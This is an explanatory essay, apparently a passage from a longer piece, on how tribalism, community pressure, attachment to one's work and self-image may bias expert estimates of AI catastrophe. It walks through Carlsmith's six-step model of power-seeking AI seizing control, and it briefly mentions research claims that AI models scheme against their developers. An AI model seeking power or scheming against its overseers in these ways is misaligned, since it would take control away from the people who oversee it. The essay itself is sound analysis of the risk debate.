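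Russell found this astonishing from people whose field had long aimed to build machines as capable as humans. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The AI100 report gave no argument, so Russell looked for a motive. "I suspect that the main reason is tribalism", he wrote, meaning an instinct to defend AI against anything that feels like an attack.

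The missing argument is weak evidence of tribalism. Reports for a general audience contain plenty of unsupported asides, and this sentence was contrasting real AI with robots in films. Suppose authors defending their field would leave out the argument nine times in ten, and authors with no such motive six times in ten. The omission would then have a Bayes factor of only 1.5. These numbers are made up, but it is hard to think of realistic ones that would make the omission strong evidence. The authors may have believed the sentence, given how limited AI was when they wrote it in 2016, or a committee may have let through a line that few of its members would have defended individually.

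Russell has better evidence that some prominent people heard warnings as attacks. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said that people arguing against AI were arguing against safer cars. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, compared fear of AI to weavers throwing their shoes into mechanical looms. Remarks like these make tribalism more plausible, but they don't show that it produced the AI100 sentence. Showing that would take something like an early draft that took superhuman AI more seriously, or panel members who privately gave it a higher probability. Russell, who calls his claim a suspicion, offers neither.

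Other academics do describe a stigma. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, as saying that until quite recently most academics dismissed research on extinction risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard University, compared their attitude to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A young researcher among such colleagues could reasonably have worried that an interest in extinction risk would hurt their career.

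The stigma has since faded. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. But AI also became far more capable over the same period. Academics who had kept quiet about their worries may have felt free to speak, or academics who had doubted the danger may have changed their minds. The shift doesn't show which happened more.

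### Rationalists and effective altruists

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with long ties to both communities, explained in 2023 why he distrusted very high estimates of AI risk, though he still put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at around 10%. One of his main reasons was that a small, intelligent community had spent years looking for arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into looking for arguments that it isn't.

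One forecaster compared the debate over AI risk to Christian theology. More people work full time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so even a fair-minded reader will tend to find the defenders' answers better, whether or not Christianity is true. The same could happen with AI risk, because people who find the case for it absurd will usually work on something else rather than spend years writing a rebuttal.

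The effect can be large. Suppose each side has ten equally good arguments, each with a Bayes factor of 1.3, so that a reader who starts at 50% and knows all twenty would stay there. If people have found eight arguments for danger and only four against, four on each side cancel, and the remaining four will move a reader who weighs all twelve perfectly from 50% to 74%. The reader could correct for this only by guessing how good the missing arguments are.

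Sempere also describes how the imbalance can sustain itself. Newcomers each have their own reasons for doubt, and a committed member can answer them one at a time. A neuroscientist, an engineer and a civil servant might each lose an argument to someone who has practised the reply, even if their objections would be strong once collected and developed.

One critic replied that people had probably put more effort into arguing against AI risk than for it, though only the shallow kind that wins a casual conversation. The critic also thought the subject was old enough for the imbalance to matter less, because the thousandth argument anyone finds adds much less than the tenth. In the example above, if people had found nine arguments for danger and eight against, the reader would be at 57% instead of 74%. Sempere's fellow forecaster conceded that many correct theories also had more advocates than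 serious critics early on. The selection argument is a good reason to be less impressed when one side seems to win the debate, but it isn't proof that the side is wrong.

Sempere suspected social pressure as well as selection. He had noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where both communities are concentrated, often came to think AI was more dangerous. He thought the movement's leaders there treated high estimates as the rational ones, which gave newcomers a strong incentive to be persuaded. The same critic answered that social pressure outside these communities was stronger and pushed the other way. Extinction by AI sounds like science fiction, and the critic had needed time and like-minded peers to take it seriously. People who move to the Bay Area encounter new arguments, new experts to trust and new friends whose approval they want, all at the same time, so a change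 of mind after the move fits both accounts.

Cascades are a danger here too. Sempere wanted to know what people in the AI industry conclude from their own work with advanced models, but worried that many had already absorbed the AI safety community's concerns. Treating their views as independent evidence would repeat D's mistake. An employee of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, described a partial defence, which was to take the estimates of people who knew more about AI and lower them to allow for the sort of bias Sempere described. This gave the employee an estimate near 5%. Concerned people might exaggerate if they expect others to discount their estimates, but another commenter had seen no sign of this.

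In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study how the AI safety community sustains itself. They examine its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career in AI because of them, and then reads the research posted there. The same community has supplied this student's arguments, experts and colleagues. This doesn't establish whether the community also discourages dissent, since a prize competition, for example, could reward agreement or disagreement, depending on the judges' criteria.

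Ahmed, interviewed in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), often met people wearing effective altruist merchandise who told her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." This suggests that people can belong without agreeing on everything, but also that some of them have friendships to protect. Ahmed had also seen forum users suggest leaving out or playing down a project's links to effective altruism. If they did so, outsiders could easily mistake members of one community for independent voices. Ahmed is a critic who thinks discussing speculative risks wastes lawmakers' time, so a more sympathetic observer might have noticed different things.

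AI safety researchers also disagree about the risks. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected and concluded that the field was more divided than outsiders might think. This doesn't rule out pressure to conform, but if that pressure were strong, there should have been less disagreement.

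A researcher who dissents could certainly lose friends, work or funding. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers at their own office or at a leading AI company. A few donors with ties to effective altruism pay for much of the work. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on it since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. Money can be a motive by itself, but it matters here because a dissenter's friends, future employers and funders may all know one another. Transformer also quotes researchers who study claims that AI models scheme against their developers. They warn of "groupthink" because most papers making such claims come from a small set of overlapping authors in a tight-knit community. But the article gives no example of someone who lost a friend or a grant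 for giving a low estimate of the risk.

The best-known account of what researchers can lose by dissenting comes from Carla Zoe Cremer, who wrote that she and Kemp had lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators and mentors over their paper *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). *Democratising Risk* argued that existing ways of studying existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar permanent disaster) were "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase harm. It criticised the field's definitions, its methods of assessing risk and its handling of uncertainty. By Cremer's account, the pair had disagreed with people about whether to publish it at all, whether effective altruist funders would stop supporting them and their institutions, and whether the scholars they criticised would be upset.

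Some effective altruists defended the movement. One thought it was unusually open to criticism, called this case an exception and asked for other examples of critics who had suffered serious personal consequences. Another, who had a personal quarrel with a third writer, attributed some of the hostility to that writer's involvement. A supporter of the pair answered that people had called the paper both too broad and too narrow, and both too harsh and not direct enough, and seemed to be looking for any excuse to dismiss it.

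Cremer's account is good evidence that critics in this community can lose relationships. People also feared losing funding, and although Cremer did not report that anyone had lost it, fear alone can keep a critic quiet. It is harder to say how common such pressure is, since Cremer and Kemp published anyway and any critics who were silenced would have left no paper to count. Their case also concerned the field's methods and leading scholars, so it is weak evidence of how the community treats someone who merely thinks catastrophe is unlikely. Sempere called estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes "probably just incorrect", and several people who disagreed with parts of his argument thanked him for writing it. Still, the 80,000 Hours employee checked with a colleague before posting a mild and friendly reply.

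### AI ethics and AI safety

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety both want to prevent harm from AI, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson joked in 2022 that the two communities "despise each other". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström, who admits to being mostly on the safety side, says he thinks this is exaggerated but partly true.

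AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) analysed 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links were between researchers in the same field. Other figures in the study make the gap look smaller. About half of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the papers used terms from both fields. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random.

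People mostly write papers with others who study the same thing, so this separation can arise without hostility. But it means members of each camp hear mostly their own side's arguments from the people they know and trust.

The main quarrel is over attention. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises them. Ethicists have an ordinary reason to object to talk of extinction if it really takes attention and money away from present harms. Otherwise, loyalty to their own camp becomes a more plausible explanation for their objection.

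In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge of distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Participants read five headlines, each with a little text, about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was and how serious it would be, although not every experiment included all three questions.

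Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people care less about present harms. In the second experiment, ratings of how serious present harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The third experiment was larger and found no such fall. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing present harms.

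This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that hearing about extinction makes ordinary people stop worrying about discrimination or misinformation. But the critics are often concerned with how parliamentary committees divide their limited time and funders their limited money. A member of the public, by contrast, can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another. Emma Hoes was careful to say in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

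Häggström points out that attention to one field could reduce the attention left for the other, or could increase attention to both. He cites Grunewald's analysis, which found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially during 2023, after two open letters had put extinction in the news. The release of GPT-4 that spring could also explain the growth, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it concerns resources rather than opinions.

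Häggström found that nearly all demands for the other camp to be quiet came from the ethics side, while safety researchers mostly complained about being told to stop. Häggström had expected such demands from both camps. The finding is an impression from reading rather than a count, and a simple explanation could be that people who think they are losing a competition for attention have more reason to complain about the competition.

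Häggström goes further and says that ethicists rarely explain why they think the arguments for extinction risk fail, and that the explanations they do give are weak. He therefore offers three psychological causes, which he labels as speculation. Ethicists who wanted to seem grounded may have dismissed science-fiction scenarios so often that they came to believe the whole subject was silly. Those who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may find it hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone. And safety advocates may have put ethicists off by talking about people who might live millions of years from now, when they could have said that AI might kill people alive today.

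Much of this has the same weakness as Russell's charge of tribalism, because it infers a hidden motive from a missing argument. Someone who studies discriminatory hiring software may not feel obliged to refute extinction scenarios, just as a cancer specialist doesn't feel obliged to refute theories about asteroids. Häggström is also a committed member of the other camp, so one would expect him to have a low opinion of the ethicists' arguments whether or not that opinion is correct. His point about safety advocates doesn't depend on that opinion, and it would be easy to test by showing ethicists both versions of the appeal.

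The alliances are not fixed either. In a public debate in June 2023, the ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued alongside Yann LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, that AI poses no existential risk. Häggström would prefer ethicists and safety researchers to unite against accelerationists, while the ethicist Émile Torres groups safety researchers with accelerationists because both movements grew out of the same futurist ideas. In Schwerter's experiment, participants' beliefs depended on which conflict was on their minds. If ethicists respond the same way, they should estimate AI risk as higher after a reminder of their quarrel with accelerationists than after a reminder of the one with safety researchers.

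## Attachment to a theory or to one's life's work

A researcher who works alone and wants nobody's approval can still find it hard to give up an idea. If a theory they have worked on for years turns out to be false, they can no longer use much of what they know, such as the standard examples and the practised replies to objections. They also have to accept that they spent those years on a mistake.

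People can be attached to their life's work without being attached to a theory. An engineer who builds AI may have no opinion about how machines come to seek power, but probably hopes the work has done some good. A high estimate of AI risk threatens that hope, so attachment to building AI should favour low estimates. Safety researchers' work seems unnecessary if AI is easy to control and futile if catastrophe is certain, so their attachment to it should favour estimates somewhere in the middle, where the danger is real and the work might still prevent it.

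Strong confidence in one's own theory is weak evidence of attachment, because people tend to work on theories that already convinced them and then learn the evidence for those theories better than almost anyone else. Better evidence comes from whether a researcher reaches the same answer when someone else lays out the question, and from what they do when a forecast fails.

### Six steps to catastrophe or six to survival

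*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) bases its estimate of about 5% on six steps that describe how AI could seize power. Soares, who put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, later grouped his conditions for survival under three headings, each with several more requirements. The state of the world has to allow someone to use AI well, researchers have to solve alignment in time, and the organisation that builds the AI has to make good decisions under pressure.

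The layout matters a great deal when someone gives each of six items 80%, and even more when the answers are less confident. At 60% each, the product is about 5%, which is the chance of catastrophe on a list like Carlsmith's but the chance of survival on Soares's. Someone who sees only one list may not notice anything odd, because 60% looks like a moderate opinion about each item.

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argued that Carlsmith had lowered his estimate by laying out his argument as a list of steps. People who try to sound reasonably uncertain give each step about 50%, so six steps push them towards 1 in 64 (about 1.6%) and three towards 1 in 8 (12.5%). Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two.

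Carlsmith had worried about framing too. He had rewritten the argument with three steps instead of six, and then as reasons why humanity would be fine, and each time he still got about a 5% chance of catastrophe. Soares replied that the positive versions didn't help, because they have humanity surviving if *any* of the reasons holds. Someone who gave each of six such reasons 50% would put survival at 63 in 64. For a real check, he suggested listing things that must all go right, such as at least 20 more years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent, safety-conscious research culture (60%). These illustrative numbers multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

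Carlsmith answered that some claims really do need many things to happen, and that the chance of lightning striking someone while a shark is eating them, just after they win the lottery, should be tiny. He also doubted that survival required everything on Soares's list, since humanity might have less than 20 years and still survive. Soares later similarly conceded that a world competent enough to meet one of his conditions would probably meet others, so adding conditions can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

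Did the lists produce these conclusions, or did each author choose a list that expressed what he already thought? One way to find out is to give both authors the same list. Soares filled in Carlsmith's six steps, in rough numbers that he chose quickly:

| Step by 2070, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 85% |
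| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Building such AI so that it won't seek power is much harder than building a dangerous version that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some of it seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
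| **All six** | **5%** | **69%** |

Most of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares remains when both use Carlsmith's list of steps. The odds implied by Soares's 69% are about 40 times those implied by Carlsmith's 5%, while the odds at 90% are only about 4 times those at 69%. The layout of the list doesn't fully explain that smaller difference, because Soares thought some catastrophes would happen without fitting Carlsmith's steps, and his figure of over 90% covers "our lifetimes" rather than the years to 2070.

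In the table, Soares's probabilities for the difficulty of alignment and for the damage spreading to all of humanity are each more than twice Carlsmith's. Those two steps together account for a factor of 5.3 in the difference between their final probabilities, and the other four together account for a factor of 2.5. Soares thinks an AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage is probably close to being able to kill everyone, so people would get few warnings. He also expects them to fail to learn from any warnings they did get, just as he thought they would continue risky research on viruses after COVID-19. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling, but pointed to how strongly countries reacted to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought an AI that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it would lead to bans and intense international cooperation.

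So these two authors' lists seem mainly to reflect views they held for other reasons. But both knew what answer they believed before they filled in the numbers, which makes the comparison a weaker test. Carlsmith deliberately made his versions consistent, and admitted he had got used to thinking in his six steps. Newcomers have no settled answer to protect, so a list could influence them much more. An experimenter could test this by randomly choosing which list newcomers read first, then comparing their estimates a month later, after they had read both.

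Carlsmith said that his central estimate of AI risk moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. Using low and high guesses for the individual steps gave anything from 1% to 40%. He also said that the friends and colleagues he discussed AI with most were heavily selected for being concerned about it, and that he tried to allow for this but found it difficult. The tenfold change in his central estimate is about as large as many disagreements between experts, and it happened without any change in his theory, friends or evidence.

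Carlsmith's estimate has since risen. By May 2022 it was above 10%, and in November 2025, when he was leaving the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, he gave a "double-digit" probability that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future. He had spent much of the previous year writing out the most promising plan he could find for making very advanced AI safe, and working through the details had made him more pessimistic. This is what we would expect if Soares is right about framing, because writing a plan forces the author to think about everything that has to go right. But AI had also advanced a great deal since 2021, which alone could have raised his estimate.

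Soares has changed his views much less. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Keeping a view while someone else comes closer to it could be a sign of attachment to the view, or of having been right earlier.

### Defending a theory after a failed forecast

Tetlock studied how experts respond when events go against their theory. From the 1980s he collected forecasts from specialists in politics and economics, and later asked many of them how they interpreted the results. In part of this research, experts estimated in advance how likely an event would be if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely if a rival view was. Those estimates determine how far the experts should change their minds once they know the outcome.

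Suppose an expert is 70% confident in a theory that gives an event an 80% chance, while the rival theory gives it 20%. If the event doesn't happen, that outcome is four times as likely under the rival theory, and the expert's confidence should fall from 70% to 37%. Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts came true became more confident, by roughly as much as their earlier answers implied. Experts whose forecasts failed changed their minds much less than they should have.

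Experts whose forecasts had failed explained the failure in several ways. Some said they had been *almost right*. Those who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could point to the coup attempt of August 1991, which they thought had nearly worked. Those who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by little more than one percentage point. Other experts said that only the timing was off, that an outside shock had intervened, or that the conditions they had attached to the forecast had never been met.

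Any of these explanations can be true, and Quebec did come close to leaving. Tetlock's best evidence of bias was that experts used them unevenly. If the Soviet coup nearly succeeded, then the experts who had correctly forecast the party's fall were nearly wrong, but experts whose forecasts had come true rarely said anything like that. The excuses were also more common among "hedgehogs", Tetlock's name for people who explained most events with one big idea, than among "foxes", who drew on many. This is consistent with attachment to a theory being part of the cause, since a hedgehog has more to lose when the big idea fails.

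People on both sides of the AI dispute have defended their forecasts in these ways. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who is now one of the best-known people warning about AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. In 2025, when hospitals still wanted more radiologists, Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

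"Only the timing was off" is a good defence if the forecaster then expects slower progress. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two versions of a theory. The fast version gives an event a 90% chance of happening within five years, and the slow version gives it 20%. After five years without the event, the forecaster's confidence in the fast version should fall from 50% to 11%. The forecaster can reasonably keep the theory, but simply extending the deadline by another five years ignores this evidence.

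The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks human extinction from AI is unlikely, has argued for decades that neural networks need help from explicit symbols and rules, like those in ordinary computer programs. In March 2022 he published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". AI then improved very quickly. In 2025 Marcus wrote that the newest models had accidentally vindicated his approach, because they did much better when they could write and run code.

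Marcus's doubts were about neural networks without such help, so this resembles the defence that the forecast's conditions were never met. He may be right about why the models improved. But before 2022 a reader could easily have taken his theory to imply slow progress, and he later counted fast progress as evidence for it. His claim would be stronger if he had said beforehand how much a neural network would be able to do once it could run code.

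Both examples concern smaller predictions, about how quickly AI will improve and what it will need to do so, because nobody can yet check forecasts of catastrophe. Experts defend theories of AI risk through predictions like these.

### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

Few researchers have described attachment to their own work as openly as Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. He had worked on AI since 1986 and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and LeCun. In 2023, he explained in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* why he had come to fear the technology he helped create, and why it had taken him so long.

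In 2019 Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which Russell argues that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Bengio understood the argument intellectually, but says he had not digested what it meant for him emotionally or for his career. He writes that he was "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophic outcomes. He still believed that AI research was good for the world on balance. He was glad that other people studied safety, and he kept working on teaching neural networks to reason deliberately.

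He also had arguments. Human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to benefit greatly long before any danger arrived. It also seemed too early to design safety measures for human-level AI, since it would probably look very different from existing systems.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its failures. GPT-4, released the following spring, reasoned noticeably better, and he thought OpenAI had probably achieved this mostly with more computing power and data rather than any new principle. Bengio had spent over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. He now thought, with 90% confidence, that human-level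 AI was 5 to 20 years away. He signed an open letter calling for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4 and began to read about AI safety.

Bengio attributes the delay to most people's desire to see themselves as good and their work as useful. The thought that their work might be very destructive is painful, so they brush it aside or turn to reassuring arguments. He told TIME that it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb.

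This fits the experiments on motivated reasoning well. Bengio looked first for ChatGPT's failures, as someone would who was asking "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome claim. He also had little obvious reason to invent an embarrassing story about himself, and he thinks biases probably still affect his reasoning, even after changing his mind.

But Bengio's history can also be explained without a motive to protect his career. Russell's argument is about machines that outperform people, and someone who accepts it but expects such machines to be a century away can reasonably work on something else. On this reading, Bengio's concern depended on when he expected those machines, and it rose when ChatGPT provided strong evidence that they would arrive sooner. A researcher with no career to protect who had believed the same things in 2019 might have changed their mind in the same month.

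Attachment could still have made him slower to become concerned. If it divided his odds of human-level AI arriving soon by 4, and each year of progress brought evidence that doubled them, he would have reached any given level of concern two years later than an unattached colleague, but by the same route and for the same stated reasons. An outsider could look for such a delay by comparing AI researchers with people who followed the field closely but had no stake in neural networks. Linguists would be a flawed comparison group because many of them had their own theories of language to protect.

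Bengio may also misremember his earlier views, because he wrote the essay after changing his mind, when his earlier calm already looked like a mistake that needed explaining. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* gives his earlier estimate as 20 to 100 years, rather than decades to centuries. The difference is small, but an estimate written in 2019, with his reasons, would be better evidence of what he thought then. His explanation also suits his new position, because it suggests that colleagues who remain calm are making the mistake he used to make. He does not press this point, and asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

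Bengio, Hinton and LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, had all devoted their careers to neural networks and had good reason to want that work to benefit the world. Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to warn about AI, while LeCun remained sceptical of the danger. So attachment to one's work can't be what decides a researcher's view, although it may be stronger in some people than in others. Bengio says he and Hinton reached similar conclusions "without talking to each other", which makes it less likely that one copied the other. Still, they were watching the same models, so an outsider shouldn't count their agreement as two independent pieces of evidence.

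Bengio also changed his mind against his own wishes. He writes that he would really like someone to convince him there is no need to worry, so wishful thinking can't explain his present view. But in 2023 he was planning to move his research towards safety, and in 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safe AI. If the danger turned out to be small, he would again have to reconsider the value of his work.

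### Other public changes of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many leading AI researchers, had less at stake. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, dated 13 November, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Patel attributes this large change to three months of debates, AI's rapid progress on problems with checkable answers, and evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research.

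Patel's earlier opinion, unlike Bengio's, was recorded at the time. According to the notes for a July 2025 episode of the Limitless Podcast, Patel gave a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across the board, by 2040. That isn't quite the same as superintelligence, but it confirms that Patel's timelines used to be longer. However, a shorter timeline for powerful AI doesn't by itself imply a higher estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

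Patel (2026) also still defends an old theory. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel recalls having argued for a year and a half that AI models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. The theory is compatible with the new forecast if AI can do much of the work of AI research before it gains those abilities, though a suspicious reader could see Patel's defense of it as a way of claiming to have been right all along.

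The safety researcher Alex Turner moved in the other direction. In 2021 Turner and several colleagues published theorems showing that, in many situations, the best strategy for most goals involves gaining or keeping power. People worried about AI often cited the theorems as mathematical support for their fears. Turner later warned against this use, because the theorems describe optimal behaviour, which training doesn't produce. In his 2024 essay "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong", he argued that some of the field's best-known reasons for expecting AI to scheme against people provide almost no evidence that it will. He gave up an interpretation that had made his own results famous, though he did not conclude that AI was harmless.

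These cases can't show how often attachment keeps researchers from giving up a theory, because those who never give one up have no change of mind to write about. They do give outsiders a reason to take Bengio and Turner seriously, since both went against years of their own work, and attachment to it would have pushed them the other way. Their conclusions are compatible, because Bengio changed his mind mainly about how soon AI will match people, and Turner about whether certain arguments show that AI will seek power.

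## Seeing oneself as sober or as an optimist

An expert with no colleagues to please and no theory to defend may still want to be level-headed. A warning that machines could kill everyone sounds hysterical to many people, and someone who takes pride in staying calm can avoid sounding that way by giving a low estimate of the risk. Someone who takes pride in being hopeful also has a reason to give a low estimate, because it fits their optimism.

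### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that fear of looking foolish keeps people from acting on AI risk, and that no event will remove this fear in time. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People hide their fear when those around them look calm.
2. They mistake the resulting discomfort for doubt about whether the danger is real.
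3. A fire alarm gets people moving because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving.
4. No event will do the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), because people will be able to dispute every sign that it is near.
5. So people who wait for an agreed sign will act too late, if they act at all.

Yudkowsky argues that people mistake embarrassment for doubt, and he illustrates this by comparing a fire alarm with smoke coming from under a door. The smoke is better evidence of a fire, since most alarms are false. If doubt were holding people back, they should hesitate more over the alarm, yet they leave when it rings and hesitate when they see smoke. He suggests a test for anyone who feels too unsure about AI to act. A person who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years imagines that everyone else shares this estimate and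 agrees on what to do about it. If acting then feels much easier, the person's hesitation wasn't about when AGI will arrive. The test isn't perfect, because many precautions work better when everyone takes them, so the person may have a good reason to find acting easier.

Yudkowsky relies mostly on history to argue that no sign will settle how close advanced AI is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Experts often call a technology distant because they can't see how to build it, but not knowing how feels much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. Milestones don't help much, because people can always conclude that the task was easier than it looked, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Yudkowsky also thinks that in every period some people play "Excited Futurists" and others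 "Sober Scientists", however close the technology is. If so, a sober remark is about equally likely whether the technology is near or far (a Bayes factor close to 1), and listeners can learn almost nothing from it about how close the technology is.

At one conference, most of the famous AI researchers on a panel agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two tentatively answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and the other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. He concluded that the panel had been saying what the audience wanted to hear, without consulting any model of future progress. But the least impressive thing AI won't be able to do is also the hardest to be sure about. Someone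 can be confident that nobody will live on Mars within ten years and still hesitate to name the smallest step that space agencies won't take in two.

### The smoke experiment

The argument starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it, even when it made them cough. If each of these students had been as likely to report the smoke as a student who was alone, someone would have done so in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³) instead of 38%, a very large gap, though eight groups is a small sample.

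Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking panicky, which would be normative influence. But informational influence could also have kept them in their seats. Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance of a fire, knows that people who are alone report smoke from a real fire 75% of the time, and sees two companions sitting still. If the companions were judging independently, both would stay seated one time in 16 during a fire and every time if there was no fire, so the student's estimate should fall to about 6%. But the student would be wrong to treat them as independent, because they are also watching the student to judge whether there is a fire.

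Katja Grace (2021), who leads a group that surveys AI researchers, points out that Latané and Darley preferred the explanation that people fail to see a danger because others seem relaxed. Students who stayed in the room reportedly said afterwards that they hadn't thought it was smoke. That fits this explanation, but students who had hidden their fear might have said the same.

Anonymous surveys should show more worry than AI experts admit in public if embarrassment is holding them back, but not if they are less worried because they treat one another's calm as evidence. Neither explanation is quite the same as protecting a self-image. Students who were alone in the room could have wanted to feel calm as much as anyone, yet most of them reported the smoke. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for the influence of other people than for that of pride in one's own sobriety.

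### Grace's reply

Grace tentatively accepts that shame makes people less cautious when others are watching, but doubts that alarms solve this problem or that people are waiting for an alarm. People often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person surrounded by actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing too. In 1979 a fire at a Woolworths store killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving. Grace isn't sure how well supported that explanation of the deaths is. Films and anecdotes are weak evidence about how often alarms fail, and people who have sat through many drills have a good reason to ignore the next alarm.

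Grace's main point, which doesn't depend on these cases, is that people usually escape danger because evidence builds up, discussion spreads, and a few brave people say early on that something is wrong and put up with the embarrassment, each making it a little easier for the next. Shame slows this process but doesn't stop it. People came to worry about climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons without any single moment at which worry became acceptable.

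Grace offers other explanations of why alarms work when they do. An alarm gives a nervous person something to point to besides their own judgement, and it gives people who want to leave an excuse that doesn't make them look afraid. Evidence about AI can gradually help in the same way. Someone who says "have you seen what this model can do?" risks less embarrassment than someone who says AI seems scary. It is uncertain how much of the original silence comes from shame, since people also stay put because they are waiting for someone in charge to tell them what to do.

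One could answer that a slow response is the problem. Governments eventually reacted to COVID-19, but earlier action would have been much more useful. Grace's process may be fast enough if AI becomes dangerous over decades, but probably not if it takes two years.

Events since 2023 support part of each account. ChatGPT was far from AGI, yet within six months of its release hundreds of researchers and executives had signed the one-sentence statement about extinction. Yudkowsky wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that ChatGPT seemed to be the only thing that "broke the logjam". That is hard to reconcile with his prediction that people would stay in much the same state of mind until very near the end, unless the end is in fact near. It fits Grace's account better, since Hinton and Bengio risked embarrassment and others followed. But ChatGPT gave millions of people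 the same thing to point to at once, which is more like an alarm than the gradual process she describes.

Yudkowsky's narrower prediction, that no sign short of AGI would convince everyone, has been correct so far. LeCun and Klainerman have watched the same progress as Hinton and remain sceptical.

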